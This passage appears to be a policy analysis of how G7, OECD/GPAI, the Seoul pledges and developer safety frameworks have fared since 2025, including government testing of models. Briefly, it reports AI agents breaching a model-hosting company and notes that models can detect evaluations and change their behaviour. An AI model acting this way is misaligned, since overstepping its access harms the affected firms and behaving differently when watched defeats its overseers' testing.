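Of the 39 answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 direct the reader to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The whole answer on how Anthropic addresses vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks is one sentence naming the hub's section on monitoring after release. A reader who wants to know what changed therefore has to compare versions of the hub.

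In an older version of that section, Anthropic described updating its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page referred to "detection methods, including classifiers". This broader wording is not firm evidence that Anthropic changed its practice, because the company may have added other methods or only described its existing ones more fully.

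The links also make the old report unreliable as a record. The report is dated April 2025, but Anthropic can change the pages it links to at any time. One answer refers readers to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it handles dangerous capabilities. Version 2.1 had taken effect two weeks before the report, whereas Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4. Someone who follows the reference now may read a policy that didn't exist when Anthropic gave its answer. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the report itself, even if they have to copy text from elsewhere. This would solve the problem with little effort.

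### Whether reporting changes conduct

The best argument that reporting changes conduct is that completing the form makes a company examine its own practices. Someone has to ask the security, legal and research teams what they do, and may discover that nobody is responsible for an important task. Participants told the OECD that the process helped with internal coordination and clarified responsibilities. Bogen and colleagues also conclude that it can help organisations find gaps, and suggest that it may push those with less mature procedures to improve them. In Hale's terms, this is a private benefit. A company would gain it even if nobody read the report, and whatever the American government thought of the code.

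Customers could add some pressure to report. Paula Goldman, who is responsible for the ethical use of technology at Salesforce, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that companies face differing national rules and need a common way to show that their AI can be trusted. Salesforce sells software to other businesses and helped to develop the framework, so its enthusiasm may not be typical.

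Customers also have to know about the reports before they can reward good ones. About half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample was probably more interested in AI governance than the average buyer. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force for the framework's first version later reported. These organisations understood the framework better than almost anyone, so their low participation suggests that the rewards for reporting were weak.

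Companies may also learn from one another's reports. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese, and found that their motives for taking part varied. According to Bogen and colleagues' summary, the researchers also met objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports. One fair reason to object is that a school and a frontier developer have little in common. But a ranking would also put more pressure on companies with weak practices, and some companies may be willing to report partly because the reports are hard to compare.

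Sceptics can reply that companies mostly describe what they were already doing. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists the Hiroshima code beside three other sets of promises, two of them from Seoul, so the same text serves four commitments. OpenAI's report is much fuller, but some of its most concrete details were already public. For example, it describes how more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4o, and it refers readers to the document OpenAI had published about that model.

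A company that follows the EU's code of practice can reuse much of the same evidence in its Hiroshima report, according to CeSIA's comparison for the OECD. In that case, European law may have changed the company's conduct, and the report only describes the result. Reporting can still be useful because it makes public some information that the company might otherwise have prepared only for a regulator.

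In April 2025 OpenAI reported that it ran certain tests, including some on unreleased models, in secure environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring. In 2026 OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could have judged from OpenAI's general answer how well its safeguards would work, though the breach doesn't prove the answer false, because it didn't cover all testing. A yearly questionnaire about procedures was also unlikely to reveal such incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* traces public knowledge of the recent ones to independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies and the firms their agents had breached.

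Reporting plausibly changes conduct at smaller companies, but the case that it does so at frontier developers is weak. A small firm may write down its procedures for the first time to answer the questions. Anthropic and OpenAI already had detailed risk policies and published the results of safety tests, so they had less to learn from completing the form. Bogen and colleagues asked in their survey whether completing the form had helped bring about changes in policy, but their published findings don't include a tally of the "yes", "maybe" and "no" answers.

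The 2027 reports should allow the first like-for-like comparison if the OECD keeps the questions stable. A company might answer in 2026 that it receives incident reports from outsiders but doesn't share its own, and in 2027 that it does both. If no law had begun to require the change, and internal records showed that the questionnaire prompted it, it would be hard to argue that the company was only restating existing practice. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain how their procedures have changed and whether the framework was the reason. Such explanations would help, though companies have an incentive to overstate their progress.

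By CeSIA's count, European law doesn't cover about a fifth of the questions in version 2.0. If companies' answers to these questions become fuller at the same pace as their answers to the rest, reporting probably has some effect of its own. If only the answers to the legally covered questions improve, the law is the more likely cause.

Comparing companies that report with those that don't is harder. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may differ from Meta and xAI because of the reports, or they may report because they already cared more about safety. The French newcomers offer a fairer comparison, because many of them probably joined in response to France's G7 presidency rather than a change in their own approach to risk. Researchers could compare them over a few years with the dozens of other organisations that pledged to report but haven't, and see whether those that report adopt new safeguards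 sooner. However, the companies that kept their pledges may also be better organised.

All these comparisons depend on what companies say about themselves. The outside auditors promised in the September accord could check the Hiroshima answers of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI against what the companies do, but the public would learn the result only if the company published it.

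## The work of GPAI and the G7 since 2025

Company reporting under the Hiroshima code depends on a questionnaire, which the G7 was badly placed to write because it has no staff of its own and its presidency passes to another country each January. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). OECD staff tested a form that same year.

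A permanent body can do this kind of work because it has employees, a budget and a meeting schedule that doesn't depend on who governs in Washington. GPAI's plenary of national officials meets twice a year to approve the work programme and decide on new members, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. A smaller steering group prepares proposals between meetings, and ministers meet as a council to set the general direction. GPAI's experts supply technical advice that officials may lack.

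If all 46 member countries paid the €20,000 a year that GPAI asks of new ones, it would collect €920,000, enough for only a small team. GPAI would therefore lose little in dues if the United States left. An American exit from the OECD would hurt GPAI far more, because the United States is the largest contributor to the budget that pays for the secretariat.

### What GPAI has produced

Canada and France proposed GPAI during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019, at first as a panel modelled on the one that assesses climate science. The first Trump administration initially declined to join because it feared that such a body would slow innovation. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) lists only one AI commitment from the G7's 2019 summit in Biarritz, and that commitment doesn't mention the proposal. The United States joined in 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer,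 helped to bring it in and presented GPAI as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. Six years later, he told the Delhi summit that his government rejects global AI governance.

The merger with the OECD's AI work made GPAI larger. The Korean news site DigitalToday reported 44 member countries in February 2026. Two new members joined that month, which probably explains why the OECD now lists 46.

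GPAI's influence is harder to trace than its membership. Its council counts the Hiroshima reporting framework, which companies have used, as one of its projects. But the G7 gave that work to the OECD before the merger, so GPAI deserves only part of the credit. GPAI also works on the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a public record of national AI policies, but it doesn't show whether any government changed a policy after reading about another country's.

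In 2023 a group of GPAI experts recommended that developers release powerful generative models only with a reliable tool for detecting their output. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on that December, requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable. The recommendation may have influenced the Act, but the Hiroshima code also called for marking such content, and the negotiators could have found the idea in several other places. The best-documented use of GPAI's work therefore involves a tool that OECD staff built and maintain. If that is typical, the merger did more to help GPAI last than its large network of experts does.

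The council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, and its members promised very little. According to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), ministers welcomed updates from the secretariat and highlighted several projects:

- tracking more national policies and collecting live data on computing capacity and investment
- making the Hiroshima reporting framework easier to use and attracting more participants
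- studying AI agents
- adding open-source tools to a catalogue for trustworthy AI
- writing a policy toolkit with countries inside and outside GPAI
- examining the effects of AI on agriculture and other sectors

Ministers set no deadlines and pledged no money, and most of the work falls to the secretariat. Nobody committed to testing models or sharing test results. But members kept the aim of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which had largely disappeared from the G7's texts by then.

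The Trump administration can easily accept a programme of data and advice, because it places no demands on American companies. The council may also be useful as a place to meet. Bae Kyunghoon, its Korean co-chair, held talks with Kratsios beforehand, but DigitalToday reports that they discussed a technology deal between their two countries.

### The G7's texts from Hiroshima to Evian

The G7's leaders write a new set of texts every year, so changes in what they are willing to endorse show up quickly.

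| Summit | Extent of the AI text | Main purpose | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, May 2023 | 6 commitments | Open talks on generative AI | "trustworthy AI"; the code that followed in October names biological weapons, hacking and self-replication |
| Apulia, June 2024 | 25 commitments | Manage risks and prepare workers | A "risk-based approach", with closer work between national AI institutes |
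| Kananaskis, June 2025 | 47 commitments | Spread AI in government and small firms | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" |
| Evian, June 2026 | One paragraph in a statement on growth | Discuss the financial and cyber effects of frontier models | "potential risks", with more sharing of information on cybersecurity |

In their Kananaskis statement, the G7 leaders (2025) used "safe" only when naming an action plan from the year before. Elsewhere they wrote "responsible" instead, and they added that AI should promote "our national security". They also dropped the Apulia promise to coordinate the work of their AI institutes. They kept the Hiroshima code, but for a different purpose. They argued that trust would help small firms adopt AI, so they would draw on the Hiroshima process and publicise its reporting framework.

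The new promises were mostly about adopting AI, and included a competition to find uses for it in government and a "roadmap" to help small businesses. The G7 followed up on this lighter agenda. By December its digital ministers (2025) had held a series of workshops and were compiling a catalogue of AI tools that governments could share.

Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, counts eight of the 47 Kananaskis commitments as recognising risks, compared with 21 of the 24 that leaders made at Charlevoix in 2018. The Charlevoix figure looks too high, because it includes several promises about training workers and one to promote companies' use of AI, which few people would call risk measures. But even without the count, the wording of the commitments clearly shows the change of emphasis.

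American policy was probably one of several causes of this change. Trump accepted the Charlevoix text as well as the Kananaskis one, and Kirton credits Canada, as host, with the deliberate shift towards rewards. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) place the change in a wider retreat, in which Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name and the EU withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI. The G20 did not make stronger promises on AI when its leaders met without the United States in Johannesburg in November 2025. Only five of their 195 commitments concerned AI, and Kirton considers most of those five unambitious.

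Shamir and Khullar argue that the G7 had easier options than regulation. Members could have studied dangerous capabilities together, for example, or shared intelligence about attacks that use AI. Neither would have required an American company to give up an advantage over its competitors.

Some of this had become urgent by the Evian summit of 15 to 17 June 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed governments with its ability to find weaknesses in software, and the American order that led Anthropic to suspend two models came three days before the summit. Yet *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026) lists nine statements, none of them mainly about AI. The leaders dealt with frontier models in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to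 discuss the opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate".

The leaders were addressing risk again, but more narrowly than in the Hiroshima code. The paragraph covers finance, jobs and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention biological weapons, systems that escape human control, the code or GPAI. The American order of 2 June was also narrow, covering only cyberattacks. The other members may have followed the United States, or the same model may have raised the same concerns for all of them.

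*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) gives a more favourable account, in which leaders agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations" and common methods for assessing AI models. That would be a significant promise if it applied to frontier models in general, but the growth statement contains no such passage. The commitment probably comes from the leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors, in which case the evaluations would mainly concern harm to children.

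### Access for "trusted partners"

At Evian, European leaders wanted continued access to American models at least as much as they wanted rules for them. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the leaders discussed a scheme to give this access to a limited number of "trusted partners". The National reported that these could be countries or companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that both sides would benefit because their financial systems are connected. Supporters also wanted to use the models to defend against cyberattacks from rivals such as China.

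Macron described something broader, a platform through which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security threats. He said there was wide agreement that it was needed and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work. Trump had therefore agreed to further talks, at least by Macron's account, but not to a written standard.

Washington's programme was for companies. By July the administration was deciding which of them could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies were eager to join and that people outside the administration understood little about the programme.

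The United States can give one ally access to AI models and refuse it to another, whereas the benefits of safety testing reach every country. This gives allies a reason to please Washington, much as the coercive version of hegemonic stability theory predicts. It gives them no reason to test models or report incidents unless the American government makes that a condition of access. Access could still improve safety indirectly, because foreign institutes can't examine a model they aren't allowed to use.

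The allies are also trying to rely less on American models. Bitter notes that AI executives from every G7 country attended the Evian session, and points to investment programmes such as the EU's InvestAI. If these programmes produced frontier developers outside the United States, a safety commitment would lose less of its coverage when the United States withdrew. This would take years, since European companies are well behind.

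The United States will have more influence over the G7's texts from January 2027, when it takes over the presidency and can set the agenda and lead the drafting. A host that disliked the Hiroshima code could deprive it of political support without repudiating it, by leaving it out of the summit's documents, as the leaders did in the Evian growth statement. The OECD could still run the questionnaire.

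### The G7 Research Group's compliance scores

Texts matter less if governments ignore them, and the G7 Research Group has tried since 1996 to measure whether they do. Its volunteers select some of each summit's commitments and search public sources for action by each member. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. They then average the members' scores and turn the result into a percentage:

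compliance = 50 × (average score + 1)

For the 2024 summit, the volunteers assessed a promise to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gives France 0 and the other seven members, including the EU, +1, for an average of 0.875, or 94%.

There is too little evidence to support Kirton's conclusion that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. He puts average compliance with AI commitments at 92%, against 78% for all subjects, but the 92% comes from assessments of only four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders made in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, one from each year. The four concerned retraining workers, sharing research, rallying support for GPAI and setting up the Hiroshima process. The group's volume *G7 France* gives an average of only 74% for a wider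 set of 22 digital commitments.

Vague promises are also easy to keep. In 2019 the G7 leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave every member full marks. The scoring doesn't measure whether a commitment caused the action, so a government could score 100% on this one by holding meetings it would have held anyway.

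*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) provides the most recent results, covering the year after the summit. It assesses 20 of 148 commitments and finds average compliance of 80%, down from 92% for the previous summit. The United States scored 73%, level with France and above Japan's 65%, so it doesn't stand out among members for failing to keep its commitments.

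Only two of the 20 commitments directly concern AI. Members promised to keep funding programmes that help small firms adopt it and to use it in energy systems. The United States received a partial score for the first and full marks for the second, an average of 75%, compared with about 89% for the other members, but a difference based on two scores means little. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) gives the United States a higher score of 84% for AI, quantum and digital promises together. That fits the report's six digital commitments, half of which are about quantum technology.

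None of the AI commitments assessed for any year required a government to test frontier models or make developers test them. The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that the Trump administration carries out G7 promises that suit it, but not of whether it would carry out a safety promise that did not suit it.

### How the OECD kept a minimum tax without the United States

The OECD has more experience of a direct American reversal in taxation. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed that multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. The agreement has no legal force of its own and relies on countries to pass laws, so it resembles soft law with a legal backstop. Those laws can collect the missing tax in three ways:

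- The country where a company earns the profit can charge a top-up to bring the rate to 15%.
- If it doesn't, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can collect the difference.
- If neither collects it, other countries where the group operates can do so.

Trump withdrew the United States from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-up taxes, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* recounts. The G7 gave way that June and agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the taxes that other countries collect on profits earned elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions turned this into a "side-by-side" arrangement, which the OECD's *International community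 agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) presents as a source of stability.

The exemption applies to financial years starting from 1 January 2026. American groups must still pay the top-up that a country charges on profits earned within its own borders. In principle any country can apply for the same treatment, but so far only the United States has qualified. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* lists the conditions, which include a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% domestic minimum tax and a tax on companies' foreign income. There must also be no material risk that large groups based in the country will pay less than 15% on their domestic or foreign profits. Members will review the system by 2029.

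Milin and Georges argue in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the conditions simply mirror existing American law. They work for a coalition that campaigns against tax avoidance, but their main technical objection is sound. The United States taxes a company's foreign profits as one pool, while the OECD rules treat each country separately. If a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other, the OECD method with a 15% minimum adds $15 for the untaxed country. The pooled method adds only $10, because the high tax in one country partly offsets the lack of tax in the other. The real American rate is also lower, between 12.6% and 14%.

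Governments still collect money under the OECD top-up tax regime, so in that sense it has survived. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Much of that will probably come from American companies, which have large operations in Ireland. The International Bar Association reports that other countries have continued to introduce the rules and that Trump has dropped the threat of retaliation.

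But coverage has fallen. American groups make up nearly a quarter of those within the minimum tax's scope, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power*. The exemption also weakens the incentive that spread the tax. Before, if a low-tax country did not charge a top-up, another country would collect the money instead. For American groups, this is largely no longer the case, so a government that wants to attract them has less reason to introduce its own top-up. Wolters Kluwer regards future adoption as uncertain for much the same reason. The agreement kept its members and much of its revenue by accepting a lower standard for the country that objected. The review in 2029 should show whether other countries have started to demand the same.

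The tax survived largely because other governments could collect it from American companies without American consent, which gave them bargaining power. The EU's AI Act gives Europe similar bargaining power over models sold there, but the Hiroshima code gives its supporters none. A comparable deal on AI might let American developers follow the White House's review and the September accord instead of the code. Tax negotiators could compare American law with published conditions, but AI negotiators would first need to see the American testing framework, which was still confidential in September 2026.

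## Developers' safety pledges and government testing of models

The Hiroshima code and the G7's summit texts leave developers to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Developers have made separate promises about that decision, and some have agreed to let governments test their models first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing arrangements for governing AI, and includes these voluntary commitments because they are the mechanism actually in use for the most capable systems. They can be the hardest commitments to keep, since a company that honours them may have to hold back a product while its competitors release theirs.

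### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The British government last added names to its list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump returned to office.

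The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered commitments. The main ones require a company to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them
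- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can do so
- tell the public how it is carrying all this out, unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its thresholds and procedures, before the Paris summit of February 2025.

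The promise to stop is stricter than anything in the Hiroshima code, but each company chooses the threshold that triggers it. The signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. A company can therefore raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross and still comply with the Seoul text.

The text also gives a special role to a company's home government, meaning that of the country where it is headquartered. For most of the leading developers, this is the US government. Companies should consult their home government on thresholds "as appropriate" and align those thresholds with the international agreements it has joined. When they assess risks, they should consider evaluations by independent testers, their home government and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

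### Which companies published a framework

In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Among the original 16, seven of the nine American companies had published one, compared with three of the seven others (Cohere, G42 and Naver). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing.

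The American companies' better record doesn't show that the pledge caused them to publish. By the time of the Seoul pledge, OpenAI already had a framework and Anthropic's had been public for eight months, since September 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are more useful cases for judging the pledge's effect, because they published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline, when they could easily have let the promise lapse because Trump had just revoked Biden's order.

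Missing the deadline has had no obvious consequences. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

### How the frameworks have changed

Companies have often revised their frameworks, usually tightening some parts and loosening others. The last two rows of the table rely on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, discussed below.

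| Date | Company | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | A threshold for models that speed up AI research | Up to six months between full assessments, instead of three; a wider escape clause |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Separate reports on safeguards | Persuasion left the framework; requirements may change if a competitor is less careful |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | None | The current security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders |
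| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Risk reports every three to six months; a public roadmap of safety goals | The commitment to pause; the promise of stronger security for future models |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | A trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Disclosure of when it redacts a public risk report | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff |
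| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal use | The earlier commitment to pause |
| By June 2026 | Meta | More detail on identifying risks | A weaker commitment to pause |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy matters most, because several other developers had modelled their frameworks on the policy. Anthropic had previously described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause if the company couldn't put those measures in place. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It also changed protection of model weights from theft by hostile states from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry.

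Anthropic's old commitment always had exceptions. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

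Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place, so the immediate effect was small. But it raised one threshold as its models were approaching it, and a threshold that moves this way gives outsiders little assurance. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without being required to.

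Ten months earlier, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These are real restrictions, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics soon singled out the clause.

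### Scores for the White House commitments

The frameworks show what companies say they will do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what companies had done. They scored the 15 companies that made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. For each company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for evidence, made public by the company itself, that it had kept that part of the commitment. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

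The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the July signers' business, in which case the promises may have changed little.

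| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers, inside and outside the company | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
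| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The highest score is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received full marks automatically. The lowest score, for protecting model weights, is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract and 23% in their table because they count Palantir as 0% in one and 100% in the other. By either figure, this was the weakest area, although companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may protect their weights well and keep the details secret. Only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

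The study can't show whether the promises survived the change of administration, because its evidence ends on 31 December 2024, twenty days before Biden left office. Researchers could use it as a baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to the companies' documents from 2026 and checking whether the scores had fallen on points that no law covers.

Companies need the government's cooperation to keep some of their promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, and both did so through agreements that gave the American AI Safety Institute access to their models. If the government loses interest in such information, a company can't keep this promise even if it wants to.

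Information-sharing between competitors is a better test, because neither EU nor Californian law requires it. In March 2025, two months after the change of US administration, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced an agreement under which its members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it reported that they had done so. This suggests that a voluntary practice grew after the United States changed course, but the forum did not disclose which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident it covered. The agreement is also limited to national security and public safety, where developers have a common interest in stopping the same attackers.

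### What the AI Safety Index grades

More recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for risks to human survival, governance, and information sharing. The areas contain 37 indicators, and the experts decided how much weight to give each one. The institute averaged their grades and converted them to a scale where an A is worth 4.

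Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for action on extreme risks from AI and chose its areas accordingly, so a company that thinks such risks are exaggerated will do badly.

The index grades safety practice, and only three of its 37 indicators concern international commitments, one each for the Hiroshima reporting framework, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. Counting signatures would be a poor way to measure whether non-binding commitments affect conduct, because signatures and practice can diverge widely. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code but came last with 0.33. Alibaba signed neither and scored 0.87. Meta refused the EU code and filed no Hiroshima report, yet came fourth.

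The index is also weak evidence about change over time. OpenAI and xAI received lower grades than in the previous edition (winter 2025), and Meta received a higher one. But the institute had added one expert and two indicators, on harms and military use, which could account for small changes in grades. Both editions came out after Trump's return to office, so they can't show what conduct was like before it.

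### How government institutes test models

Companies paid some of the outside testers whose work the index considered, which limits the testers' independence. A government institute doesn't get its income from developers, and it may have classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that private testers lack. Britain set up the first such institute after its summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the United States soon followed.

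Testing before release usually begins when a developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished model. The developer may provide a version with some safeguards removed, so that testers can find out what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. They might ask it to break into a practice computer network or correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure. They also try to get around the safeguards on the version the public will use. The institute then gives its findings to the developer, which can fix the problems, delay the model or release it anyway.

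The institute has no power over the last step, and the tests can miss things. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Outside tests may also come too late to cover a company's own use of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use.

Developers did not reliably give governments access to their models even when Washington supported testing. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. But according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute the promised access. So later gaps in testing are not necessarily evidence of an American retreat.

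The institutes also formed an international network, which the United States convened in November 2024 for a working meeting on AI-generated content, methods for testing models and principles for assessing risk. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American centre still convened it in 2026.

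The network has kept its members, and its new name suits a group that compares methods. But shared methods don't give an institute access to models. It needs the developer's agreement to test one, and in 2026 it became clear that it could also need the American government's.

### Washington's request about British testing

At some point before October 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It then reversed the decision, so developers could give the British government early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The Telegraph first reported the story on 11 October, and The Straits Times published Reuters' account the next day as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not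 immediately respond to Reuters.

The account relies on one newspaper's reporting and omits when and why the administration made the request and whether the companies complied. The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic may explain the request. It covered all foreign users, which would have included British testers, and officials who saw foreign access to powerful models as a security risk might also have wanted to restrict access to unreleased ones. The reversal came less than two weeks after the September accord and two days after Trump's task force demanded that developers report security incidents, so it fits a wider move back towards safety measures.

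If the report is right, this is the clearest known case of the US government interfering with a safety commitment between American companies and another government. It did not interfere with Hiroshima reports, which describe a company's procedures but don't give foreigners access to its models, as testing does. Commitments that hand over something valuable seem more likely to attract the US government's attention, and they are also the most likely to uncover a danger.

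The administration apparently made a request with no statute behind it, but after June developers had good reason to take such a request seriously. Britain had little to bargain with because its institute depends on voluntary access. The European Commission can at least demand to evaluate a model on the EU market, though that is different from seeing one before release. Declining to sign the Paris statement didn't protect Britain either.

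A developer that refused Britain access at Washington's request would probably not have broken the Seoul commitments. They mention independent evaluators but don't promise access to any particular foreign institute, and they let the home government decide which other official bodies are appropriate. The drafters may have given home governments this role to reassure them about national security, but it also lets Washington suspend foreign testing without asking a company to break its commitments.

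The reversal is still mildly encouraging. Britain had kept its institute and staff, so developers could resume sharing without rebuilding the arrangement. But during a gap of a few months, a developer could release an important model that the institute had not examined.

### Whether competition erodes the pledges

The US government can interrupt testing, but competition probably explains more of the retreat in developers' safety frameworks. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

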